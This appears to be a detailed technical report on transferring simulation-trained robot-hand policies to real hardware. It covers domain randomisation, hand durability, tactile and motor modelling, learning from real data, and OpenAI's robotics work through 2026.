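OpenAI trained the policy on a simulated eight-sided prism, but with randomisations it had designed for the block. The median number of goals reached fell from 30 in simulation to 5 on the robot, where the ten trials ended at 27, 15, 8, 8, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The real hand failed at about 11 per cent of the goals it attempted with the prism, compared with 5 per cent with the block. The prism's simulated score was also lower than the block's, so part of the difference comes from the prism being harder to turn. Chance may also have contributed, as the mean scores on the robot differ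 by 11 goals with a standard error of about 6, and the team tested the two objects at different times. Andrychowicz and colleagues thought that further tuning and additional randomisations might improve the transfer.

In a brief experiment with a ball, for which Andrychowicz and colleagues give no scores, the hand managed only a few turns in a row. They suggest that, besides the missing variation in how objects roll, the cause may be that a rolling object is more sensitive to small imperfections in the hand that the simulator left out. A ball may roll into a small dent in the palm or change direction there, while a block resting on a flat face will usually stay put.

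Randomising the rolling settings might be enough if the missing variation was the cause, but if the imperfections were to blame, the simulated hand needs a more accurate surface. Akkaya and colleagues varied rolling friction for the Rubik's Cube in 2019 but published no new test with a ball, so the cause remains unknown.

Transferring to a new task is harder than transferring to a new object. The block policy's only instruction is the rotation still needed, so it cannot be told to press a button. The chief executive of Zhongke Huisi, a Chinese maker of industrial hands, expects some of this specialisation to last, and told 杨 (2026), in *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？*, that hands could become versatile within limits, but that one trained in a factory might be unable to cook.

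### What randomisation cannot add

The block sometimes got stuck because one of its edges caught in a screw hole in the physical hand. OpenAI's simulated hand had no screw holes, so no variation in the block's friction, weight or size during training could produce this situation.

In an October 2019 blog post about the Rubik's Cube result, robot-learning researcher Alex Irpan argued that varying friction or mass cannot make up for a force that the simulator leaves out. His example is a pair of magnets in a simulator that doesn't model magnetism.

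Suppose the magnets lie at rest near each other on a table. The simulated force between them is zero, so they don't accelerate, whatever their simulated mass. Changing the friction doesn't help, because friction only resists motion. The magnets therefore stay still in every simulator in the distribution, while the real ones may snap together.

An engineer who knows about magnetism can add it to the simulator. Irpan was more worried about effects that nobody has thought of, especially in contact, which is hard to reproduce in simulation. He observed that many of the best transfer results involve vision, where lighting and textures are easy to vary, or tasks with simple physics. Most interesting manipulation depends on physics that is hard to simulate.

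He also pointed to OpenAI's own calibration test, in which a better model of the fingers roughly tripled the number of cube rotations. If randomisation could cover any error, that correction should have mattered much less. Irpan concluded that domain randomisation replaces some of the engineers' work on the simulator with computing time, and that the exchange is a poor one if the simulator has serious systematic errors. (He also wrote that ADR never narrows its ranges, which is incorrect, but the argument doesn't depend on this.)

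Irpan described two ways in which the field might develop, and found both plausible:

- Robot learning comes down to building detailed simulators with many adjustable properties and running them with enormous amounts of computing power.
- Randomisation never becomes good enough by itself, however much computing power is available, and serves only as preparation for learning from real robot data.

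### How a policy might tolerate a missing force

OpenAI accepted Irpan's premise. Akkaya and colleagues write that ADR cannot randomise effects that the simulator doesn't model, so they added random disturbances. The best reply to Irpan is that a policy can cope with a force without predicting it. The block policy receives the block's position about twelve times a second, so if something pulls the block to the left, the policy can push it back, whatever the cause. Random pushes in training give it practice at this and favour grips that leave some margin for error.

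The size of the random pushes used in training matters. Suppose a magnet in the block pulls it sideways with half the block's weight, an acceleration of 4.9 m/s². OpenAI's pushes in 2018 had a standard deviation of 1 m/s² in each direction, so training would almost never have included one that strong. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* uses a standard deviation of 6.67 m/s², about two-thirds of gravity, so a pull of 4.9 m/s² would be routine in its simulator. There, a new disturbance occurs every 1.5 to 150 seconds on average.

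A magnet also differs from a random push because its pull doesn't fade and depends on where the block is. The random network that OpenAI added in 2019 is closer to a magnet, since its forces depend on the positions of the fingers and the object. Akkaya and colleagues also varied its strength between joints and between pieces of the cube, so in some simulators a single finger behaved much worse than the rest. A network with random weights is unlikely to imitate one particular fault closely, and even less likely to imitate a screw hole a few millimetres wide, although Akkaya and colleagues are right that a powerful enough network could in principle imitate any fault in the motors and tendons.

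The 2018 policy is the best evidence that a policy can tolerate at least some effects that no setting of the simulator reproduces. The simulator had rigid fingertips and no tendons, yet the policy could turn a block with a real hand that had rubber fingertips and stretching tendons.

When OpenAI removed the added effects, the median on the robot fell from 13 to 2. This test doesn't show what the random forces achieved on their own, because the team removed them together with the delays, backlash and lost markers. Engineers had added those other effects because they already knew about them, which fits Irpan's view that somebody has to identify the problem first. Akkaya and colleagues don't compare results on the real hand with and without the random network.

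An experimenter could test the disagreement by hiding a magnet in a block and fixing small steel plates to the palm. Two policies would train in a simulator without magnetism, one with random forces and one without. Tests with increasingly strong magnets would show how large a force missing from the simulator a policy can handle after training with random forces. The answer probably depends on whether the force requires a small correction or a different strategy. A policy can push back against a weak pull, but if an edge of the block is caught in a hole, pushing harder may only wedge it in, and the hand has to lift the block out.

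### The glove, the blanket and the plush giraffe

In OpenAI's informal tests with the glove, the tied fingers, the blanket and the giraffe, the real hand kept making moves with the Rubik's Cube, but nobody measured how much its performance dropped. Akkaya and colleagues write that the policy was clearly not trained on these disturbances, yet some are closer to the training conditions than others. The giraffe pushes the cube, and training had included random forces and twists on every piece of it. The glove changes the friction, which had also varied in training, but it changes the shape of the fingers too. Tying fingers together departs further from training, because moving one finger then drags another along. The blanket hides the cube from the cameras, but Akkaya and colleagues don't report how much of the cube was hidden or for how long.

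A few successful moves are also weak evidence of how much a disturbance reduces the hand's reliability. If the hand succeeds at each move with probability p, it completes p / (1 − p) moves on average before failing. With the sensor-equipped cube and no disturbance, p was about 97 per cent, which gives an average of around 33 moves if the number of moves is not capped. If the glove reduced p to 90 per cent, the hand would fail more than three times as often per move but still complete nine moves on average, enough for a convincing video. Even the worst undisturbed trial reached five moves.

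Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts, filmed in a scene arranged to avoid difficulties. OpenAI's paper gives no sign that the team selected its clips this way, but it doesn't state the number of attempts. The tests show that the glove and the other disturbances did not stop the hand immediately, but they can't establish whether performance suffered or whether the policy would still work under other changes.

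### What a measured test would need

A proper robustness test would start with a disturbance the experimenter can set to known values, such as the block's weight. A rubber glove is unsuitable because it changes friction and shape together. For a policy trained on blocks of 50 to 150 grams, the team might test blocks of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 grams. The results would show whether performance falls steadily beyond 150 grams or collapses at some point.

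The team would have to test the weights in random order throughout each day. If it tested the heaviest blocks last, wear on the hand could look like an effect of weight. Recording whether each trial ended in a drop or a timeout would also help distinguish a hand too weak to move a heavy block from one that lets it slip.

Such a test needs far more trials than the ten OpenAI usually ran per policy, because the number of successes before a failure has a standard deviation about as large as its mean. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a weight halves this mean, a team would need roughly 30 to 40 trials at that weight and as many at the reference weight. Testing five weights would take 150 to 200 trials. Policies trained with identical settings can transfer very differently, so the team should repeat the whole test with several of them.

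Published tests of this kind on real hands seem to be rare. *D-REX* comes closest among work from 2025 and 2026 because it varies one measured property, but it studies grasping and covers only values outside the training range. *ViserDex* provides a useful comparison of normal and bad light, but tests only those two conditions. For turning an object within the hand, there is still no good curve showing how performance changes with distance from the training conditions.

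### The same policy on a changed hand

In 2019, OpenAI reran its 2018 block policy, unchanged, on a robot that had changed since the original trials. The table compares the rerun with the original results for the block and the prism. Each row covers ten trials on the real robot.

| Test | Mean in simulation | Mean on the robot | Median on the robot | Share of attempted goals failed on the robot |
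|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, 2018 | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 | 5% |
| Prism, 2018 | 29.0 | 7.8 | 5 | 11% |
| Block, same policy in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 | 20% |

The ten trials in 2019 ended after 17, 10, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 goals. The mean fell by 14.8 goals, about 2.6 standard errors, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. A year of changes to the hand thus reduced performance more than switching to a prism did, though the prism policy had extra training.

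OpenAI had also changed the simulator, where the old policy's score fell by 22 per cent, compared with 79 per cent on the robot. The simulated median was still at the cap of 50 successes, which hides some of the simulated loss, but anyone relying on the simulator would have badly underestimated the problem.

OpenAI had added rubber to the fingertips, rewired the tracking lights, enlarged the pulley that bends the wrist, and improved the devices that keep the tendons tight. The engineers had also reset each motor's maximum torque by hand to the lowest value that still let the joints reach their commanded positions. Akkaya and colleagues attribute the fall in performance to the changed set-up in general. They did not reverse the changes one at a time, so nobody knows which of them caused the fall.

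Two of the changes could have taken the hand outside the 2018 training conditions. The extra rubber may have raised the friction beyond the range used in training. The new torque limits may also have been outside the training conditions. The 2018 simulations varied how strongly a motor responded to an error, but the published list of randomisations doesn't include the motor's maximum force, which is on the 2019 list.

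Most of the changes were meant to make the hand more reliable, and they did. The wrist tendon lasted more than three times as long as before, and the finger tendons lasted roughly five to ten times as long. Improving the hardware can therefore make a policy fail, just as wear can.

### How long the hands last

OpenAI's trials lasted minutes. A full block trial, with 50 goals at about five seconds each, takes a little over four. A robotic hand in a warehouse has to run for weeks, and recent reports suggest that many can't.

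Pei calls durability the first bottleneck for putting robot hands to use. In *人形机器人的寿命短板*, 彭 (2026) reports a customer's account that some hands from Inspire Robots, a large Chinese supplier, broke after lifting about 5 kilograms some 50 times. The hands were cheap, at under 10,000 yuan a pair. Inspire called this an isolated case and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles under load in its own tests. Without a shared test, a buyer can't tell how long the hands will last.

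In the same article, an engineering head at Geek+, which makes warehouse robots, says a robot there makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, while leading hands are rated for 300,000 to 500,000. At that rate a hand would reach its rated life in one to two months, and these are fairly simple hands with few degrees of freedom. Pei cautions that such figures don't establish how often a hand needs replacing, because the loads and the definition of failure may differ. Geek+ chose a three-fingered hand for its own robot, partly because it leaves more room for sturdy motors and cables.

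More complex hands may not last much longer. The chairman of Zhongke Huisi told 杨 that hands with many joints and touch sensors cost from over 100,000 to several hundred thousand yuan, but last only a few weeks to two or three months in continuous industrial work. He said their tendons lose tension and are hard to maintain. His company is promoting a hand whose tendons can be replaced in three minutes, so he has a commercial interest in stressing the problem.

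The robot maker Figure found that the forearm failed most often during its trial at BMW, according to Pei. Lee (2026), in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, quotes Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics, who told IEEE Spectrum that many current designs sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture. The magazine itself concluded that hands built to human proportions are for now good only for research and demonstrations. Prices are falling as Chinese suppliers compete, but Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, reports that developers have yet to prove that multi-fingered hands can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost.

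A policy may start to fail long before the hand breaks. Pei reports that the ORCA hand completed 10,000 cycles without a failure, but in the durability test described earlier, the skin on two of its fingertips had degraded after 2,000 to 4,000 grasps. The motors and tendons still work then, but the friction at the fingertips may no longer match the training conditions. Akkaya and colleagues built a monitoring system that recorded sensor data and raised an alarm when, for example, a tendon broke. It could also reveal slower changes in the set-up, but the policy received none of this information.

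Frequent replacement also makes differences between hands important. Two hands of the same model can differ in tendon tension, friction and the zero points of their sensors, and replacing a tendon changes some of these. Even the *Aero Hand Open* team, which transferred its policy without further training, had to adjust the scaling of the cable movements and the resting pose on the physical hand. Pei finds little evidence that contact-heavy skills transfer directly between hands of different shapes. Transfer between hands of the same model should be easier to test, by running one policy on several of them, but OpenAI published no such comparison.

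## Can better contact models and real-world data close the remaining gap?

Varying a simulator's settings can't add a physical effect that the simulator lacks, so researchers have tried other ways to narrow the reality gap. Some simulate touch and force more accurately, some measure the simulator's errors against a real hand and correct for them, and others train on data from the real hand.

### Why contact, torque and touch are hard to simulate

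When a rubber fingertip presses on a cube, the rubber flattens and touches the cube over a small patch. A larger patch helps the finger resist twisting. The simulators used to train robot hands mostly treat the finger and the cube as rigid and often simplify their surfaces, so they model this patch inaccurately. Programs that compute how soft materials deform are more accurate, but they are too slow for training that takes billions of steps.

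A simple simulated motor delivers whatever torque the controller requests. A real motor drives the joint through gears with friction and slack, and the torque it can deliver falls as it speeds up. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Reality Gap*, a project at the technology company ByteDance, describe this limit as

τ_limit = τ_0 (1 − |q̇| / q̇_max)

where τ_0 is the torque at a standstill, q̇ is the speed of the joint and q̇_max is its speed with no load. At half its top speed, the motor can deliver only half its standstill torque. A policy that trained without this limit may count on a fast, strong push that the real finger can't make. Most hands also have no torque sensors in their joints. They report the electric current in each motor, and the relation between current and torque can shift with temperature and supply voltage.

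Touch sensors add errors of their own. A reading depends on the material over the sensor, how the sensor is mounted and where the object presses. Pressing one spot on a soft fingertip can also trigger neighbouring sensors. Chen, Mukadam and colleagues used the sensors' raw signals in PTLD, the touch-based system described earlier, because the processed force values lagged and depended on earlier loads.

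### Reducing touch to on or off

One solution is to use on/off touch sensors, so that the simulator only has to predict whether the hand touches the object, not how hard. In *Rotating without Seeing* (2023), Yin, Huang and colleagues covered one side of a hand, from palm to fingertips, with these sensors and used reinforcement learning to train a policy that rotates objects by touch alone. They chose the sensors because they were cheap, covered a large area and narrowed the reality gap.

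Other systems use touch in richer ways. RotateIt, from *General In-Hand Object Rotation with Vision and Touch* (2023), combines it with vision. Robot Synesthesia (2023) represents contacts as points in space, so the policy can combine them with points from a depth camera. AnyRotate (2024) uses simulated touch to rotate objects whichever way the hand faces. Chen, Mukadam and colleagues argue that this line of work still relies on simplified contact models, such as a single point per contact, which lose much of the force and shape information that real sensors provide.

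Even on/off signals can differ between the simulator and the robot, because a simulated sensor may switch on too early or too late. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning*, measured this on a LEAP Hand with 44 on/off touch signals. They recorded about nine and a half minutes of the hand touching a sphere and a cylinder, then replayed the same joint movements in the simulator. A program searched for the values of three settings that made the simulated signals match the real ones most closely:

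- how close the object must come to a sensor on the palm or finger links before it switches on
- how quickly pressure fades as it spreads through the soft fingertip
- how much pressure switches on a fingertip sensor

Calibration cut the average error in the timing of first contact from 426 to 96 milliseconds. Agreement about which sensors were on at each moment improved much less, from an F1 score of 64.2 per cent to 70.5 per cent, where 100 is a perfect match.

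Luo and colleagues then trained a policy to pick up objects using only touch and joint angles. In simulation, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each of ten objects, then trained a single network to imitate the successful grasps. On the real hand, this network succeeded in 27 of 100 attempts, 16 of 50 with the ten training objects and 11 of 50 with ten new ones. The difference is only slightly more than one standard error, so there is little evidence that new shapes were the main problem.

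The success rate in simulation was 52 per cent, although the real test was somewhat stricter because the hand had to lift the object 3 centimetres instead of 1.5. For some objects, the success rate fell much more than average. The ball went from 56 per cent in simulation to no successes in five real attempts, slipping out of the grasp every time. Slipping caused 35 of the 73 real failures, emergency stops caused 23, and in the other 15 the hand closed without getting hold of the object. Calibrating the sensors corrects when the simulated hand detects contact, but it doesn't correct the simulated friction between the hand and the ball.

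It is also unclear whether calibration helped the real hand. The main results table lists the score of 27 for a policy trained with calibration, but an appendix lists the same score, with the same split of 16 and 11, for a policy trained without it. Either calibration made no difference or one of the descriptions is wrong. The evidence is better for another step, in which the network first learned in simulation to reconstruct the object's shape and position from touch. Without that step, the real hand succeeded in only six of 100 attempts.

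Grasping without sight can succeed far more often than 27 per cent of the time. In *Why Look at It at All?* (2026), a simulation-trained policy succeeded in 98.3 per cent of real attempts with 18 objects, 12 of which were not copies of training shapes. The robot's fingertip sensors measured force in one direction, and its printed fingertips were elastic, which helped keep contact stable. Luo and colleagues mostly used rigid printed objects, which slip easily. The two tests used different objects and set-ups, so they don't show that measuring force works better than on/off touch. In Luo and colleagues' simulated tests, the two kinds of signal worked about equally well.

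### Simulating how hard a finger presses

Dong and colleagues went further and simulated force. They used the XHand, a five-fingered hand with 12 motors and 120 touch sensors in each fingertip. To simulate a sensor, their program works out its position from the joint angles and finds the nearest point on the object's surface. If the sensor lies inside the object, the program counts this as contact and treats the depth as a measure of how far the rubber would have been squashed. The force is then

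f = k × d

where d is the depth and k is the stiffness of the rubber. This is the equation for a simple spring, and it is quick to compute for thousands of simulated hands. Tests of the real rubber showed that its response was close to a straight line at the forces the hand normally uses.

The policy receives only the total force and the average contact position for each fingertip, not all 600 readings. The average gives more weight to sensors that are pressed harder. If one sensor is pressed 0.1 millimetres deep and another, 4 millimetres away, is pressed 0.3 millimetres deep, the contact centre is 3 millimetres from the first sensor. If the real rubber is twice as stiff as the simulated rubber, the simulated force will be half the real force, but the contact centre will still be correct because the stiffness, k, cancels out of the average. The location of a contact should therefore transfer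 more reliably than its strength.

The team also needed a substitute for joint torque, which the real hand can't measure. They pressed on each fingertip with various forces and recorded the motor current, then did the same in simulation and recorded the torque. Both rose roughly in proportion to the force. Dividing each by its maximum therefore puts them on the same scale:

I / I_max ≈ F_real / F_max,real  and  τ / τ_max ≈ F_sim / F_max,sim

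The calibration maps a simulated torque at 40 per cent of its maximum to a current at 40 per cent of its maximum on the robot, so the resulting forces can differ. If the simulated finger can press with 12 newtons and the real one with only 10, a value of 0.5 produces 6 newtons in training and 5 on the robot. The measurements also came from slow, steady pushes, so the match may be worse when the fingers move quickly.

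During training, Dong and colleagues also varied the slack in the gears, the limit on torque at speed and other motor properties. They then ran the policies on the real hand without further training.

The first policy grasps an object with a requested strength between 0 and 1. Grip force rose roughly in proportion to the request, and the team believes this is the first transfer of controllable grip force to a multi-fingered hand entirely from simulation. But the strongest grip was only about 2.1 times as forceful as the weakest. If that ratio covers the full range of requests, even the gentlest grip used nearly half the maximum force, which could be too much for a fragile object. The hand also grasped irregular objects that were not in the training set, but the team shows these grasps only in pictures and gives no success rates.

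The second policy turns a cube about one axis, a quarter turn at a time. A small motion sensor inside the cube measures its orientation. The team trained versions with different inputs and ran each about ten times on the real hand.

| Inputs to the policy | Mean quarter turns in a row |
|---|---|
| Force, force-weighted contact position and cube orientation | 25.1 |
| Without force | 13.2 |
| With force, but contact position not weighted by force | 12.2 |
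| Without force, and contact position not weighted by force | 7.5 |
| No touch | 1.1 |
| All touch inputs, but no cube orientation | 11.2 |
| All inputs, but orientation written as a quaternion | 2.9 |

The gap between 25.1 and 1.1 is nearly five standard errors, so touch clearly helped this hand. But its policy could locate the cube only through touch, so the result doesn't support Dong and colleagues' conclusion that touch is indispensable for turning a cube. DeXtreme's policy, which used cameras instead of touch sensors, also averaged 25.1 successes, though on a different cube task.

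The policy in the last row of the table receives orientation as a quaternion, four numbers that contain the same information as the six used in the best policy. Changing the format alone cut the mean from 25.1 to 2.9. The team explains that each orientation corresponds to two different quaternions, which makes learning harder. The other rows are therefore harder to interpret, because how well a policy trains can affect its score almost as much as what it senses, and the team reports only one policy for each set of inputs.

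Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) published a shorter paper in July, also called *Closing the Reality Gap*. It describes the same work, so it is not an independent replication. The method and most of the abstract match, and the real-robot scores are identical down to the individual trials. Zhe Zhao and Zhibin Li are on both author lists, although the other names differ.

### Learning the simulator's errors

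Dong and colleagues had to identify each fault in the simulated motors before they could model it. Another approach is to record how the real hand responds and let a neural network learn how that differs from the simulation. Liu, Wang and Li (2025) used this approach in *DexNDM* to rotate objects within the hand.

A network could try to predict the motion of the whole hand from all its joint angles and commands. That would take a lot of real data, because the joints can be in so many combinations and the object pushes on them differently in each. DexNDM predicts each joint separately, from that joint's own behaviour. In simplified form,

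q_j(next) ≈ f_j (recent angles of joint j, recent commands to joint j)

The network doesn't receive the forces from the object and the other fingers as inputs, but those forces affect how the joint has been moving. As with HORA, if a joint keeps stopping short of its commanded positions, the network can infer resistance and predict that the next movement will fall short too.

The whole method has four steps:

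1. Train a rotation policy in simulation.
2. Let the real hand collect varied recordings of its fingers interacting with objects, with little human help.
3. Train the joint models on these recordings.
4. Use the models to adapt the policy's commands to the real hand.

If a model predicts that a joint will move too little, the adapted command can specify a larger movement. Because each model covers one joint, the recordings don't have to include every combination of finger positions in the final task. Liu and colleagues report that the models also work when the hand handles objects in ways that differ from the recordings.

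With this correction, a single policy rotated animal figures, small objects and long bars, about several axes and with the wrist at different angles. These shapes vary much more than the cubes and cylinders used in most touch experiments. Long bars are hard to turn because a small error at the fingertips moves the far end a long way. Liu and colleagues report a maximum length-to-width ratio of 5.33, which matches a bar measuring 16 by 3 by 3 centimetres, but their project page also shows bars measuring 20 by 3 by 3 centimetres, a ratio of about 6.7.

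The method corrects how the fingers respond to commands, but it can't directly correct how an object slides, because the models predict only the joints. The models are also specific to one hand's motors and joints, so a different hand would presumably need its own recordings.

Learned corrections may help tendon-driven hands like OpenAI's the most, because the relationship between their motors and joints is complicated. Pei describes a network that predicts the force in each tendon to within 3 per cent of the maximum motor force. It reduced the measured gap between simulation and reality by 41 per cent and made real fingertips follow a reinforcement learning controller 50 per cent more accurately. The test covered finger movement but not turning an object. Pei also notes that hands with a small motor at each joint avoid much of the problem, but they produce more heat and have limited finger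 strength.

*Neural Robot Dynamics* (Xu et al., 2025) replaces more of the simulator with a neural network. The network predicts robot motion over more than a thousand simulated steps, and engineers can train it further on recordings from a real robot. In principle, this training could correct errors that adjusting an ordinary simulator's settings cannot, but only if the recordings include the motion that the simulator gets wrong.

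### Learning entirely on a real hand

Training on the robot avoids the reality gap, because the real hand includes every effect a simulator might miss, but getting enough practice is difficult. In *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019), Nagabandi and colleagues trained a Shadow Hand to roll two Baoding balls around each other in its palm with less than four hours of real experience. OpenAI's 2018 block policy used about 100 years of simulated experience, more than 200,000 times as much.

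The saving came from model-based reinforcement learning. Unlike PPO, a model-based method first learns to predict what each command will do, then uses the predictions to choose commands that should earn a high reward. The model learns about the hand and the balls from every recorded movement, even if the attempt fails.

This went well beyond the tube-turning experiment of 2016. Still, four hours of practice produced only one skill with one kind of object, and more practice causes more wear on the hand. Most later work has therefore used simulation to teach the basic movement and real data to correct it.

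In 2024, for example, Wang, Yuan and colleagues used recordings from the real hand to refine a simulation-trained policy for spinning pen-like objects. Chen, Mukadam and colleagues object that such methods often keep only the successful recordings, so the refined policy can do little better than the one that produced them.

### Teaching a real hand to interpret touch

PTLD avoids this limit by collecting its recordings with a better-informed policy. It also never simulates touch.

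In simulation, Chen, Mukadam and colleagues trained a policy that receives the object's position and orientation as well as the joint angles. The extra information made it about 19 per cent better at rotating objects than a policy given only joint angles. They then ran it on a real Allegro Hand surrounded by four depth cameras, which tracked a marker on the object. As the hand worked, they recorded its touch signals alongside the policy's internal summary of the object's state. They trained a new network to produce the same summary from touch and joint angles, so the hand no longer needed the cameras.

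At first this touch network made mistakes, which led the hand into situations that the recordings didn't cover. The team therefore recorded the hand while the partly trained network controlled it, used the cameras to work out what the network's summary should have been, and added these recordings to the training data. Three rounds of 30 two-minute recordings gave about 180 minutes of real data for each policy.

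PTLD corrects the policy's information about the object, but the commands still come from a policy trained with simulated physics, so errors in how it moves the fingers can remain. The cameras also limit the quality of the training data. With a cube, the camera estimates drifted, and the touch policy performed better than the camera-based policy used to train it.

The large gains described earlier came mainly from cylinders. The team recorded and tested with the same collection of objects of varying shape, weight and surface, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar shapes. All the tests used one hand with one arrangement of touch sensors.

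### Correcting individual fingers

Some errors are in the movement itself. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations*, a 2025 paper on fastening screws, uses a simulated fastener without threads, so the policy learns how to rotate it but not how it resists turning. On the real robot, a person moves the arm and decides when to switch on the simulation-trained finger movement, while a computer records joint angles and touch for further training. The person doesn't have to control every finger, and the new data reflects the resistance of real threads, which the simulation omits.

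In *ReDex*, Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2026) let people correct single fingers. They trained two policies for an XHand in simulation, using HORA's method with domain randomisation. One flips an object through 90 degrees and the other turns a screwdriver. On the real hand, the fingers were still well coordinated, but one could let go too late or press too weakly. When that happened, a person selected the finger with a keyboard, which made it less stiff, and pushed it into place while the policy kept controlling the other fingers.

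Copying the corrected joint angles isn't enough, because they don't record how hard the finger pressed. A finger might stop at 40 degrees against a phone while pushing on it firmly. Told to go to 40 degrees, it would barely touch the phone. Li and colleagues therefore computed a target slightly inside the object:

a = q + K⁻¹ Jᵀ f

Here q stands for the measured joint angles and f for the measured fingertip force. The matrix Jᵀ converts this force into joint torques, and the chosen stiffness K converts the torques into extra angles. The target might become 43 degrees, and the finger keeps pressing because it can't reach that angle. A new network then learned to imitate the corrected attempts using joint angles and fingertip forces.

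The team ran 25 trials per object with each policy, with nobody correcting the hand.

| Task and object | Simulation-trained policy | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a block | 4 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Flip a phone | 3 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Turn a normal screwdriver | 26% of a full turn | 95% |
| Turn a small screwdriver | 33% | 99% |
| Turn a large screwdriver | 19% | 92% |

These gains are far too large to be due to chance. Achieving them required 30 successful corrected attempts for each flipped object and ten for each screwdriver. For the block, the person spent a total of 2.4 minutes guiding the thumb, compared with 13.2 minutes guiding the thumb and index finger through the whole movement. Those times exclude failed attempts and resetting the object.

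The improvement has several sources, including real training data and a sense of touch, both of which the original policy lacked. In a smaller test with the block, a policy trained on the corrected movements without touch succeeded in four of ten trials. Adding touch raised this to six, and the full method, with force-based targets and smooth transitions between corrected and uncorrected movement, reached nine. Ten trials are too few to rank the parts by how much they helped.

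Li and colleagues also tried keeping the original policy and training a second network to adjust its commands. Using the same real data, one version of this approach flipped the block in three of 25 trials and the other in one of 25, no better than the original policy. The team attributes this partly to the small number of corrections. DexNDM, however, successfully adjusts a policy's commands using a different kind of data.

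In ReDex, the new network learns by imitating recorded examples, not by reinforcement learning on the robot, and each object needs its own network. Li and colleagues warn that the new network may perform less well in unfamiliar conditions than the original policy, which was trained on many variations in simulation.

### New objects and other hands

The methods differ most in how far their improvements extend beyond the data used to obtain them. A dash means the cited source gives no result.

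| Method | Error it addresses | Real data used | New objects | Another hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Timing of on/off touch | 9.5 minutes of touching two shapes | Ten, with 22% success | – |
| Dong and colleagues | Simulated force and motor torque | Force and current measurements for each finger | Grasped, but no success rate | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Response of joints to commands | Recordings collected mostly without human help | Many shapes with one policy | – |
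| Nagabandi and colleagues | All simulator errors, by not using one | Under 4 hours for the Baoding balls | – | Trained separately on a three-fingered hand |
| Chen, Mukadam and colleagues | Missing information about the object | About 180 minutes per policy | Mostly the same objects as in the recordings | – |
| Li and colleagues | Placement and force of fingers | 10 or 30 corrected attempts per object | Each object trained separately | – |

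Corrections to the hand's own behaviour, such as DexNDM's, should carry over to new objects more easily than corrections to a particular grip. A motor responds much the same way whether the fingers hold a bottle or a toy, but the right moment to release a phone may be wrong for a thicker block. The results in the table fit this idea, although no experiment has compared the methods on the same task.

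Moving to another hand is harder for all of them. Li and colleagues used the same model of hand as Dong and colleagues, but neither team reports running its policy on a second copy of that hand. The second copy's touch sensors might give different readings for the same contact. Pei finds little evidence that skills learned with one type of touch sensor work with another.

The sensors on a single hand also change over time. Chen, Mukadam and colleagues recorded two minutes of readings without contact before each session and subtracted them from the later signals. Li and colleagues reset their magnetic sensors before every attempt, but the readings could still drift during an attempt, and the policy could not distinguish drift from a change in grip.

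## What role does reinforcement learning now play in training robot hands?

OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020, a year after announcing the Rubik's Cube result. Since then, many robot makers have turned to training on human demonstrations. But reinforcement learning in simulation is still the main way to teach a hand to turn an object in its grasp. For many other skills, it now improves or supports a policy trained by imitation.

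### Why OpenAI stopped

Zaremba's main reason was a lack of data. According to VentureBeat, he said that this was holding robotics back and that OpenAI could make enormous progress wherever it had data. The Rubik's Cube policy had practised for 13,000 simulated years, but only with one kind of cube and one kind of hand, and that experience would not help a robot open a door. A language model, by contrast, can learn about thousands of subjects from text that people have already written.

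The robotics team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data it generated itself. By 2021 Zaremba believed that pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, offered "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'". He still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued with it, but OpenAI's goal was artificial general intelligence, and he thought some components were missing for that. Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, reports that he had no regrets about the investment and suggested the work might resume once video models were powerful enough.

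OpenAI stopped working on robots but kept using reinforcement learning. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that other approaches led to faster progress, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its output. The decision reflected the company's priorities and doesn't show that simulation-trained hands had reached their limit. Other laboratories later used cheaper hands to turn more varied objects.

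### OpenAI's second robotics team

OpenAI formed a new robotics team in 2024 and announced a partnership with Figure, a maker of humanoid robots. The partnership ended in February 2025, when Figure said it would develop its own AI.

This time OpenAI invested in data from physical robots. It began building a data-collection laboratory in San Francisco in February 2025, and by early 2026 about 100 people worked there in three shifts, according to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), which cites Business Insider. In September 2026 the company listed 27 robotics jobs, up from 11 in May. The jobs covered motors, sensors, low-level control and manufacturing as well as data collection, according to 虎嗅's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026).

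Two months later OpenAI disbanded the separate team. The researchers joined its main research group and the hardware staff joined its applied division, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). The company told Fortune that it remained committed to general-purpose robots. It is still developing a humanoid, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to show publicly in 2027. In October he said the robot's "brain" was harder to create than its body, according to *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026).

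OpenAI explained that its general models had begun to control robots directly. At the start of 2026, its researchers had expected to build on video models such as Sora, much as Zaremba had suggested five years earlier. They changed course after connecting robots to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. The company was also under pressure to cut costs after a reported quarterly operating loss of $10.9 billion, which may have contributed.

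In a simulated manipulation test by NVIDIA, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 51 per cent for specialised robot policies. The model needed a set-up with OpenAI's coding tool Codex to reach that score, and scored 66.3 per cent when it generated its output directly, according to 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*.

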